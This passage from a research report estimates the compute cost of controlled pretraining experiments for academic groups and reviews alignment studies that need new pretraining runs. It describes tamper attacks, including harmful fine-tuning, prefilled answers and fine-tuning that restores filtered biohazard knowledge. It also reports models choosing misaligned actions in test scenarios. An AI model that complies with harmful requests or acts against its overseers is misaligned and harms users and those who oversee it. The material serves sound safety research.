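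Rental prices may have started to fall since then. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. The calculations below use $2.74, which could be too high for a project that starts in 2027.

### Renting or owning

The cost of an owned machine depends mainly on how much of the time it is busy. Suppose that a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, a round figure for illustration, and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. Electricity comes on top. Morrison and colleagues' figures for the 7-billion-parameter pretraining run work out at 1.3 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, including cooling and the rest of the server, which at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour is about 19 cents. If the machine is busy for a share *u* of its life, each useful H100-hour costs, in dollars,

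$$\frac{300{,}000}{8 \times 35{,}040 \times u} + 0.19$$

An owned machine costs $1.26 per H100-hour if it is in constant use, less than half the October rental price, but $4.47 if it is in use only a quarter of the time. Owning becomes cheaper than renting at $2.74 when the machine is in use more than 42 per cent of the time. If the server costs $400,000, that threshold rises to 56 per cent. Neither threshold accounts for repairs or the salary of the person who looks after the machine.

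Renting also lets a group with enough money run all the seeds of a pretraining experiment at once and find problems sooner, because 48 chips rented for 3 weeks cost the same as 8 rented for 18 weeks. A group that owns 8 chips has to run its seeds one after another, but it can repeat a failed run without asking a funder for more money.

### A budget for six runs

Take the smallest design with some claim to being a controlled experiment, with two arms and three seeds in each. Every run trains a 7-billion-parameter model on the compute-optimal 140 billion tokens, which takes 172 H100-days at 40 per cent utilisation. The total is

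$$2 \times 3 \times 172 \approx 1{,}030 \text{ H100-days}$$

or about 24,700 H100-hours. The table compares this with six runs on the scale of Olmo 3, each repeating the whole shared base.

| | Six runs on 140 billion tokens | Six runs like the Olmo 3 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| H100-days | 1,030 | 61,600 |
| Cost at $2 an hour (Ettinger and colleagues' assumption) | $49,000 | $3.0 million |
| Cost at $2.74 (completed rentals, October 2026) | $68,000 | $4.1 million |
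| Cost at $3.53 (median advertised price, October 2026) | $87,000 | $5.2 million |
| Cost at $11.06 (Google's list price, July 2026) | $273,000 | $16.4 million |
| Time on one machine with eight H100s | 4.2 months | 21 years |

The smaller experiment would cost $68,000, which is within the range of an ordinary research grant. A group that owns eight H100s could finish it in a little over four months if nobody else used the machine. Adding images at the highest ratio Wu and colleagues tested, with enough extra compute to keep the same text loss, would raise the cost to about $79,000.

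These sums assume that every run works the first time. If preliminary work and failures take a third of the total, as they did for *LinMix*, the group needs about 1,550 H100-days, which would cost $102,000 or take just over six months on its own machine. If development takes as large a share as it did for Olmo 3's pretraining, the group needs about 3,270 H100-days, which would cost $215,000 or take more than thirteen months.

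A careful group can probably stay near the lower figure by doing most of its tuning on small models. Ettinger and colleagues used small-scale experiments to make decisions about Olmo 3, the largest of which had 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. At 40 per cent utilisation, one such run takes about 18 H100-days, a tenth of what a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter run takes. Settings that work at 1 billion parameters may not be the best at 7 billion, so the group should still keep some money for a full-size trial.

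At Olmo 3's scale, the experiment is impractical on one machine, however carefully it is planned. A single run would occupy eight H100s for three and a half years. All six runs would take 1.48 million H100-hours, almost exactly as many as the Allen Institute used for all the final runs in the Olmo 3 family at both sizes.

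## What computing academics have and what they use it for

A group that had eight H100s to itself could finish the six compute-optimal runs of a small controlled experiment in a little over four months. Most academics who have answered surveys have fewer and older GPUs, and can use them for only days or weeks at a time. Some countries also offer researchers time on public supercomputers, and the largest allocations are enough to pretrain a competitive 7-billion-parameter model several times.

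### What academics say they have

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked academic AI researchers what hardware they could use for a single project, rather than what their whole department owned. Fifty people at 35 institutions answered, about 60 per cent of them PhD students. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four GPUs for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Data-centre cards such as the A100 were more common than gaming or workstation cards, but only 10 per cent of respondents had access to H100s. Most could not rent more GPUs, since 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing.

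Four A100s provide 28 A100-days in a week, about 5 per cent of a compute-optimal training run for a 7-billion-parameter model. In four weeks they provide about a fifth.

Only 17 per cent of the respondents said that they used their GPUs to pretrain models, all with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Between 70 and 80 per cent fine-tuned models, ran finished ones or trained small ones, and 57 per cent analysed models. Two thirds rated their access to GPUs at 3 or lower on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. One respondent sometimes waited two or three days for GPUs to become free, and another said that waits were much longer around deadlines. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer.

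Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, so researchers with strong feelings about computing power may have been more likely to answer. They surveyed only 50 people, so 17 per cent is eight or nine respondents, and the true share could plausibly range from about 9 to 30 per cent. The survey is also more than two years old.

Published papers provide a much larger sample, with similar results. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on large pretrained models from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. Among accepted papers that reported a GPU count, the median was four. The team also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects lasted a median of 123 days.

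Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, collected hardware details from 13,921 papers at three leading conferences on language processing. They calculated each paper's total computing speed by multiplying the number of GPUs by each chip's peak speed. The median total rose from 91 trillion FLOPs per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the rated speed of four A100s. The increase came from newer chips and from more papers that used three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7 per cent of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more, and H100s were still less common than A100s.

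Four A100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 136 days for one compute-optimal 7B training run, which is longer than the median project lasted in the survey by Hao and colleagues.

These figures describe only what researchers chose to report. Chen and colleagues found that only 38.5 per cent of the papers they examined named both a GPU model and a number of GPUs. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues compared the published number of GPUs with the first author's account. In 46 per cent of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments left out of the final version, and in 15 per cent the author had used fewer. Few papers report how long the GPUs were used, so a listing of eight A100s could mean an afternoon of use or three months.

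### The dispute over the compute divide

The typical paper is a poor guide to how far universities have fallen behind companies, and studies of that question reach conflicting conclusions. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) describes a wide gap. From 650 notable models, it picked out those in the top quarter for training compute for their period. Academic labs made about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams from industry alone made 81 per cent. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released that year, companies working alone made 16 and universities working alone made one. The trend seems to have continued. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites figures showing that industry produced nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024,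 and that Epoch AI found none from academia.

Besiroglu and colleagues also found that academics wrote a smaller share of the papers in areas of machine learning where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" became more common in abstracts. They studied about 1.2 million publications from 25 areas. Between 2012 and 2021, a 10 per cent rise in such words went with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers written by academics alone. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 per cent. This is only a correlation. Companies may have moved into these areas because they were profitable and brought large-scale methods with them, in which case the academic share would have fallen even if universities had plenty of GPUs.

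At the same time, academics turned to models that companies had already trained. At NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, the number of papers studying BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. The later data from Hao and colleagues fit this pattern. Researchers used Meta's open-weight Llama models most, and 13.3 per cent of papers dealt with pretraining, 36.1 per cent with post-training and 48.7 per cent with the use of finished models.

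Besiroglu and colleagues worry mainly that if universities can't take part in large-scale training, the people best placed to examine it independently will know less about it. Academics can criticise a company's methods without risking their jobs, and they are more likely to publish what they find. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, about 81 per cent of all-academic teams released their code, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was 32 percentage points lower. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend that public computing programmes give priority to work on safety, security and interpretability (the study of how models compute their answers).

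A survey by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University found evidence to the contrary. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from AI researchers in the United States, mostly from mid-2022. Respondents answered questions about the project on which they had used the most computing power in the previous five years. Academics had spent significantly less money on it than people in industry, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. Academics were also not significantly more worried than people in industry that a lack of computing power would limit their future contributions.

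Computing power wasn't the respondents' main problem either. Ninety per cent rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant project, while 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy more or better computing power. However, 76 per cent had revised a project at least sometimes in the previous two years because they lacked computing power, and academics were more likely than people in industry to say that their need for it had grown faster than their access to it.

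Hao and colleagues report on their project page, *Chasing Compute*, that computing power correlates with whether a paper is accepted but not with whether it comes from a university or a company. The full paper qualifies both findings. It compares accepted and rejected papers only at ICLR, because the other seven conferences don't publish their rejections. Rejected papers used fewer GPUs on average, but the two distributions were very similar. The paper also notes that industry dominates at the highest computing speeds, although the number of GPUs differs little between universities and companies.

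Much of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. An H100 can do about 14 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per hour as an RTX 3090, so researchers who use the same number of GPU-hours may use very different amounts of compute. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips. Besiroglu and colleagues found that NeurIPS papers with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful as other papers did. If both results hold, academics used as many GPU-hours as industry researchers but got perhaps a fifth of the arithmetic. The NeurIPS result needs some caution because the paper gives its sample size as 2,333 papers in one place and 519 in another.

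The studies also define industry differently. Gelles and colleagues found their industry respondents through job titles on LinkedIn and a list of AI start-ups, and most people with such jobs do not pretrain large models. Hao and colleagues classified each paper by its senior author's first affiliation, so a project led by a professor counts as academic even if a company supplied the GPUs. Besiroglu and colleagues put such collaborations in a separate category.

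The most important difference is between typical projects and the largest ones. In the papers that Hao and colleagues examined, the median was four GPUs but the mean was 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. Chen and colleagues found that the top fifth of papers in each year from 2020 to 2023 accounted for 84 to 90 per cent of the GPU capacity reported. Papers with industry involvement were in this group more often, and they still reported more capacity after the team adjusted for year, conference and topic. Typical academic and industry projects can therefore be similar in scale, even though companies run most of the very large ones.

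Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model is one of those very large projects, so Besiroglu and colleagues' evidence is more relevant to it than a survey of the whole field. The survey helps explain why more academics do not complain about a lack of computing power. Its researchers told AIhub that academics with little computing power had already settled into subfields and projects that need less of it. In the survey, the academics who used the most computing power were also the most worried. A researcher who gave up on pretraining years ago may truthfully report that computing power does not hold back any current project.

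Academics can do influential work on small machines. Chen and colleagues found that having ten times the GPU capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year. Most of the highly cited papers came from outside the top fifth by capacity. But citations don't measure how much anyone would have learned from experiments that nobody could afford.

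### The largest public allocations

National facilities offer far more compute than a typical university cluster. The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers free time on public supercomputers, chiefly Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, which has 5,448 GH200s. In 2026, *AIRR compute opportunity*, a call from UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, let each project apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use within six or twelve months. Newcomers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months through a simpler route, described in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*.

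The table compares these allocations with the two kinds of 7B run, counting one GH200-hour as one H100-hour. The compute-optimal run takes about 4,130 H100-hours, and the Olmo 3 7B base took about 246,500.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Compute-optimal 7B runs | Runs like the Olmo 3 7B base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four A100s for a week (typical in the 2024 survey) | 672 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| AIRR, newcomers' maximum | 10,000 | 2.4 | 0.04 |
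| AIRR, 2026 call, minimum | 50,000 | 12 | 0.2 |
| AIRR, 2026 call, maximum | 1,400,000 | 339 | 5.7 |

The newcomers' route provides the equivalent of fewer than five GPUs in constant use, but that is enough to train two compute-optimal models, one for each arm of a comparison. The smallest allocation in the main call is enough to run the six-run experiment twice. The largest is enough to train the Olmo 3 7B base model five times and complete most of a sixth run. Spread over a year, it equals about 160 GPUs in constant use, which could finish one such run in a little over two months.

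UK academics can now apply for enough GPU-hours to pretrain at this size, but the hours are hard to get. The call gave priority to materials science, fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Alignment is not on the list, so an alignment project would have to fit under AI for scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms and software tools. Applicants also had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research could not progress without more of them, which favours groups that already have a cluster.

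UKRI also asked applicants to review one another's proposals, and used a partly random draw to choose among the strong ones. Successful projects receive no money, so groups have to fund salaries from elsewhere. The government can pause a project's access if it needs the machine for something urgent, which could disrupt a long training run. The call closed on 17 July 2026, according to the change record for *AI Research Resource* (2026).

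Academics also compete with companies for the same machines. The government's Sovereign AI Fund, which supports start-ups, reports in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran without a break. The government plans to expand the AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030.

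In the United States, the closest equivalent is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which has run as a pilot since 2024. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* puts the combined speed of the pilot's first machines at about that of 5,000 H100s. Most of these machines were already in use for other research and were available to the pilot for only part of the year. Allowing for this, CSET estimates the pilot's total compute at roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and notes that no single project could receive all of it.

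Allen and Taufer report that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Divided equally among them, CSET's total would give each about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs even at perfect utilisation, which is less than two thirds of the compute for one compute-optimal 7B run. The estimate is crude because CSET counted only the initial machines and many projects wanted far less than an equal share. It still suggests that the pilot suits many modest projects better than a few large pretraining runs.

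American researchers can also apply for time on university supercomputers through ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) programme. Small requests get quick approval, while large ones go through competitive review. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71 per cent of users of these national machines and used roughly three quarters of the computing time. Well-equipped universities therefore still have an advantage despite free access, with staff who have more experience with large machines and more help with applications.

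Both programmes are changing. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. In September 2026, the NSF awarded $35 million for a centre that will plan a permanent version of NAIRR. Supercomputing centres in San Diego and Texas run the new centre, with San Diego in the lead. Allen and Taufer ask whether the new arrangements will reach researchers at institutions with fewer resources, and whether those researchers know how to use them.

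The NSF has also funded new machines, including Nexus, a supercomputer for AI-based science for which it awarded Georgia Tech $20 million in 2025. Its planned speed is more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, Nexus will be about as fast as 400 H100s. At that speed, training the Olmo 3 7B base model again would take the whole machine nearly four weeks, and any single project will get only part of it.

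Another NSF project concentrates its resources on a few models. In 2025, the NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), which the Allen Institute for AI leads with several universities. OMAI aims to build fully open multimodal models for scientists, so most academics will benefit more from the checkpoints and data it releases than from time on its cluster. These releases will help groups study how a model develops during training, but won't help those that need a version trained on different data.

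### Apertus: public institutions pretraining at scale

Switzerland has gone furthest in showing that public institutions can pretrain large models themselves. Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed the Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. Both were trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Olmo 3 7B was.

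Pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model took roughly 6 million GH200-hours, which implies about 30 per cent utilisation by the 6*ND* estimate. At the same utilisation, the 8-billion-parameter model would have needed about 670,000 GH200-hours, or 28,000 GH200-days. The largest UK allocation would therefore be enough to pretrain the smaller model twice, but the larger one would need more than four such allocations.

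The Swiss team could do this because it had a large public machine and permission to use a large part of it. The Alps supercomputer in Lugano has more than 10,000 GH200s, and the 70-billion-parameter run used as many as 4,096 of them at once. A respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey mentioned the same machine, which had not yet arrived, as a resource for all Swiss universities. Six million GPU-hours is about 7 per cent of what 10,000 GPUs can supply in a year, so a single model could use that much without displacing most other research. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, renting the same time would cost about $16 million.

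Researchers from several groups at these institutions also worked on one family of models with the supercomputer's engineers, instead of dividing the machine into hundreds of small allocations. Even with enough computing time, a single university group would have struggled to find enough people who could keep thousands of GPUs working together.

This arrangement suits training a shared model better than running a controlled experiment. The compute used to train Apertus is easier to justify because many researchers can use the checkpoints. Training a second 8-billion-parameter model that differed only in its pretraining data would take another 670,000 GPU-hours, perhaps to answer one team's question.

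## Alignment questions that need a new pretraining run

Few groups can get the computing time for a controlled pretraining experiment, so it is worth checking first whether a question requires one. A question needs one if the suspected cause acts during pretraining and researchers cannot add or remove that cause in a finished model without changing something else that could explain the result.

### Applying the test

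Tice and colleagues ask whether text about AI, such as stories about murderous computers, affects how a model behaves. Adding more such stories to a finished model takes little compute because it requires only fine-tuning. But the model is then trained on them last and in concentrated form, so any effect could be due to the timing as well as the content. Removing the stories is harder, because "unlearning" methods train a model further until it stops showing certain knowledge, and the outcome then depends on the method as well as on what the model has lost. Fine-tuning can therefore show that stories about AI can change a model, but to find out whether the stories already on the web have done so, researchers have to train a model from scratch without them.

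Studying data filtering, in which developers remove documents on a hazardous subject before training, also requires a new pretraining run, because a finished model has already been trained on those documents.

Most architecture changes also require a new pretraining run, because a network's weights are fitted to the architecture they were trained in. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a safety-related example called gradient routing, in which the training program directs what the model learns from dangerous documents into a chosen group of weights that the developer can later delete. A related method moves this knowledge into newly added neurons after pretraining, so a research group could try it on an existing checkpoint. Testing whether gradient routing during pretraining removes more of the knowledge would require a new run.

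Studying the effects of joint training on images and text also requires a new pretraining run, because at least one model in the experiment has to be trained on images from the start. A group that starts from a text checkpoint can only add images late, and released late-fusion and natively multimodal models differ in too many other ways to compare fairly.

### Marking good and bad text

Much of the later work builds on a small 2023 experiment by Korbak, Shi and colleagues. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* tested whether a model behaves better if it learns people's preferences during pretraining instead of afterwards. The team trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. The training had three aims: avoiding offensive language, not revealing personal information, and writing Python code that follows the language's style guide. For each aim, an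 automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text. The control models had ordinary pretraining, while the others used the scores in one of five ways.

The most successful of these, conditional training, puts a marker in front of each sentence to show whether its score was good or bad. The model learns to predict markers and sentences together, which means maximising

$$\log p(c_1, x_1, c_2, x_2, \ldots, c_n, x_n)$$

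where $x_i$ is a sentence and $c_i$ is its marker. The model still learns from bad sentences, but as examples of bad text. A user who wants good text starts the model off with the good marker. This reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and the models did about as well as the controls on language tests.

Korbak and colleagues then compared this with fine-tuning. They switched the control model to conditional training either halfway or nine tenths of the way through, so every model processed about the same amount of text. For personal information, where lower scores are better, the model with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the model with markers in the second half and 0.0023 for the one with markers in the last tenth. A fine-tuning study could not have shown that an earlier start helps more. The comparison also favored fine-tuning, since a tenth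 of the training budget was far more than developers usually devoted to it.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. The team, from Carnegie Mellon University and two companies, rated web text for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and used the ratings to filter 600 billion tokens. A language model rewrote moderately harmful passages as educational material, and the worst ones as moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. The team also scattered a warning marker through harmful text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure discards the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker.

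Maini and colleagues mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. After ordinary safety fine-tuning, the rate was close to zero for all the models. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety. The rate rose to 38.8 per cent for the model pretrained on raw web text, but only to 8.4 per cent for the model with the full recipe. A study that tested the models straight after safety fine-tuning would have found almost no difference.

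The evidence that the markers must be introduced during pretraining is weaker than it looks. The rate was about 30 per cent for a model trained with the markers only in fine-tuning, and about 8 per cent for one trained with them in pretraining. But the first model apparently started from ordinary pretraining, while the second also had the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral lessons, which alone had brought the rate down to 20 per cent. If so, the markers removed about 12 percentage points in pretraining and about 9 in fine-tuning, a much smaller advantage for introducing them early.

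*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a cleaner control. The team, at Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. A small safety classifier labeled each passage of up to about 100 words as safe or unsafe, and the team inserted the label after the passage. An unsafe label also ended the document, to teach the model to stop writing there. One model was trained with the labels in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the control had them only in fine-tuning.

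The model trained with verdicts in both stages recognised 91 per cent of unsafe responses, compared with 80 per cent for the model trained with them only in the later stage, but it raised slightly more false alarms. When an attacker fine-tuned the models on harmful examples, the model trained with verdicts in both stages kept giving them for much longer than the other, which soon stopped.

This protection depends on who controls the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues assumed that a company fine-tunes the model for its customers, mixes about 30 of its own examples into their data, and prompts the model to begin with a verdict. Without those two measures, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7 to 79.5 per cent. The method would therefore do little for an open-weight model, which anyone can fine-tune without them.

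### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether developers can make an open-weight model lastingly ignorant of knowledge that might help someone build a biological weapon. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about related but harmless biology.

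The control model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which came to about 8 per cent of the corpus. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. Less strict filters sent some or all of them to a small classifier and kept those it labelled harmless. Even the most compute-intensive filter added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

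When the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the control model got 36.3 per cent of the questions right and the strictly filtered model got 24.4 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In multiple-choice form, the scores were 43.0 and 35.4 per cent, perhaps because the models could use the wording of the options to rule some out. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 44.9 to 43.2 per cent.

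O'Brien and colleagues also tried to get the same result by fine-tuning the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. In ordinary tests, the model then showed about as little of the dangerous knowledge as the filtered models did. But the knowledge soon came back when they fine-tuned the model on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, while the filtered models still lacked it. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous subjects. That attack takes only about 17 hours on two H200s, which the researchers acknowledge is not much in absolute terms. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good data than computing time.

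Filtering pretraining data cannot stop a model from using information it is given later. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when given a passage that contained the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety methods, points out the same problem with online search tools. Circuit breaking stopped models from using supplied passages, so the two methods work well together, but none of the combinations resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it documents.

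Filtering also depends on the quality of its labels. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents loses good text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, filtering fails when developers have found only half of the harmful samples, but localising knowledge in chosen weights can still work.

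Experiments on filtering pretraining data to improve a model's behaviour have had mixed results. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering worked well for reducing offensive language, though it sometimes made the model less capable. But when Maini and colleagues trained a model only on the safest text, the attack success rate rose from 38.8 to 43.8 per cent. They suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. The two teams measured different behaviours, and a model that rarely uses offensive language unprompted may still help with a harmful request.

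O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference is between knowledge and propensity. Precise facts about virology come from a small number of documents, so a model trained without those documents cannot state the facts. Rudeness, or a readiness to comply with requests, needs no particular facts and can develop from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. The explanation fits the results, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

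A model can infer knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, as Li and colleagues showed in an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. They classed a statement that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, and an answer to a request for such a drug as harmful. They trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, and for some of the models they removed every harmful example from the data. Those models could still work backwards from the harmless statements. They gave harmful answers 31 per cent of the time when an attacker wrote the first words of the answer, and 43 per cent after further fine-tuning. Removing all mention of harmful effects almost entirely stopped this, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73 to 54 per cent. When the training text included safety verdicts instead, the rates of harmful answers in these two tests were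 8 and 2 per cent respectively, and accuracy was 75 per cent. Real biology is less tidy, but the result shows why a filter that works on facts may not work on conclusions that a model can draw from other facts.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues studied propensity directly. The table shows how often each of their four base models chose the misaligned action. The team had written synthetic documents about the scenarios in the first column of results, but not about those in the second.

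| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text (control) | 45% | 40% |
| Most material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good conduct had by far the largest effect. The training data contained about 2,800 of them for each matching scenario, so a low score on those scenarios might mostly reflect familiarity. But the score was equally low on the other scenarios, which is evidence against that explanation. Documents about bad conduct made no difference outside the situations they described.

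Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the control model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the control after post-training. This is a little like Maini and colleagues' finding that a model benefits from some exposure to harmful text, though neither team has shown how such exposure would help.

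By the test above, only part of this experiment needed new pretraining runs. Adding the good documents in just the last tenth of training brought most of the benefit, so a group could study that effect with far less compute. But fine-tuning could not have shown that a model with little material about AI in its corpus behaves better than one trained on ordinary web text. That comparison has a small confound, because the filtered model was also trained on somewhat less varied text. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, including texts about sinister non-human minds in general, and the team replaced it with repeats of other documents.

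### The cost of the runs, and how much so few can show

The next table gives the computing time for a single pretraining run. The first two figures are estimates that assume 40 per cent utilisation, and the other two come from the teams. Training a model of the size that Maini and colleagues used takes about 30 H100-days per 100 billion tokens.

| Study | Parameters | Tokens per run | H100-days per run |
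|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | 3.3 billion | 0.07 |
| Li and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 100 billion | 30 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 650 |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 830 |

Korbak and colleagues' models took less than two H100-hours each, and New York University's computing centre provided the machines. O'Brien and colleagues paid for pretraining through a $476,000 contract. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, one of their runs would cost about $43,000, so the contract would cover eleven. The models they released come from four pretraining runs, some of which they finished in several ways. The rest of the money presumably went on trials, failures and a higher hourly price. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs for developing the filters, and the team ran its fine-tuning attacks on the public Isambard cluster. Tice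 and colleagues also used Isambard. Their control was O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered checkpoint, and renting GPUs for the other three runs would have cost about $164,000.

At these prices, teams train few models. Tice and colleagues say they could not afford to repeat runs with different seeds, and their error bars reflect variation across eight wordings of the questions. With one run per arm, a gap must exceed about 2.8σ for chance to be an unlikely explanation, where σ is again the standard deviation between seeds. The 36-point drop from the good documents exceeds that threshold unless σ is nearly 13 points, which would be extraordinary. The 14-point drop from filtering exceeds it if σ is below 5. The 6-point rise from the bad documents requires a σ of about 2 or less and did not appear in the other scenarios, so it is weak evidence that training on documents about bad AI makes a model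 worse.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated their attacks but, judging by their results, not their pretraining runs. Comparing models trained with different filters partly makes up for this. They finished each of two filtered pretraining runs in two ways, and the four resulting models scored between 24.4 and 26.8 per cent on the harder version of the biology test, well below the control's 36.3. On LAMBADA, a test of reading comprehension, the same four models ranged from 47 to 54 per cent for no obvious reason. The evidence that the filtered models lack hazardous knowledge is therefore convincing, but the experiment could easily have missed a small loss of general ability.

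Li and colleagues trained models at four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, which makes their result somewhat less likely to be due to chance. The models with verdicts in pretraining resisted attacks best at every size. Korbak and colleagues had three separate aims, and conditional training performed best or nearly best on all of them.

### Doubts about larger models

The largest models in these experiments are far smaller than those that leading companies sell, and they have had much less post-training. If heavy post-training overrides what a model learned in pretraining, the experiments provide little evidence about the systems that worry people most.

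The best evidence for this objection is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. Tomek Korbak, who had led the 2023 experiment, and his colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of the 2025 reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, trained another on the same amount about bad AI, and left a third unchanged. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, without any safety training.

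The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, but with smaller gaps. In tests based on conversations, some from real ChatGPT use, the good and bad documents had mostly similar effects, and the models trained on them did at least as well as the model trained on neither. When the models used tools to carry out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning changed the models' behavior more than the documents had.

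This is more a failure to generalise than a failure to replicate, because OpenAI did not pretrain from random weights and used about a sixteenth as many synthetic tokens as Tice and colleagues used in their full training run. Its researchers say that using more documents, or adding them earlier in training, might work better. They also did not test filtering. But their tests were much closer to real use than a choice between two written options, so anyone who hopes to make a commercial model safer by adding stories about well-behaved AI should take the result seriously.

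Other evidence on size is mixed. Tice and colleagues cite research in which the effects of pretraining persisted more strongly with larger models and more data. In Li and colleagues' experiment, including verdicts in pretraining remained an advantage in models of up to 4 billion parameters. However, the models given verdicts only in fine-tuning improved so quickly with size at recognising unsafe text that the gap might become small in a much larger model. Filtering could also become less effective with size if larger models are better at inferring missing facts from those that remain.

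Many people use open-weight models of around 7 billion parameters, so a method that makes these models resist tampering is useful even if it doesn't work on larger ones. But O'Brien and colleagues' models are weaker than the best models of that size, because the researchers stopped training once the control model got half of the public WMDP-Bio questions right.

### Safety in text and safety in images

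All of these experiments on language used text-only models. O'Brien and colleagues list multimodal models among those to train next. One reason to train them is that the filter searches for words, so it would miss a diagram of a laboratory procedure with a bland caption. They also note that real biological work may require multimodal reasoning, which their questions do not test.

Another question is whether training a model on text and images together from the start affects how well refusals learned from text carry over to images. A model that has learned from text to refuse a certain request may still comply when the same request arrives as a photograph of a handwritten note. One possible reason is that it learned to refuse before it had seen any images and never learned to apply the refusal to them. Joint training might then help, because the model would learn about harm in words and pictures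 at the same time. It might also make no difference, if words and pictures end up with similar internal representations either way. Brown and colleagues found that when images are introduced during training can affect a model's performance on visual tasks, but they did not test safety.

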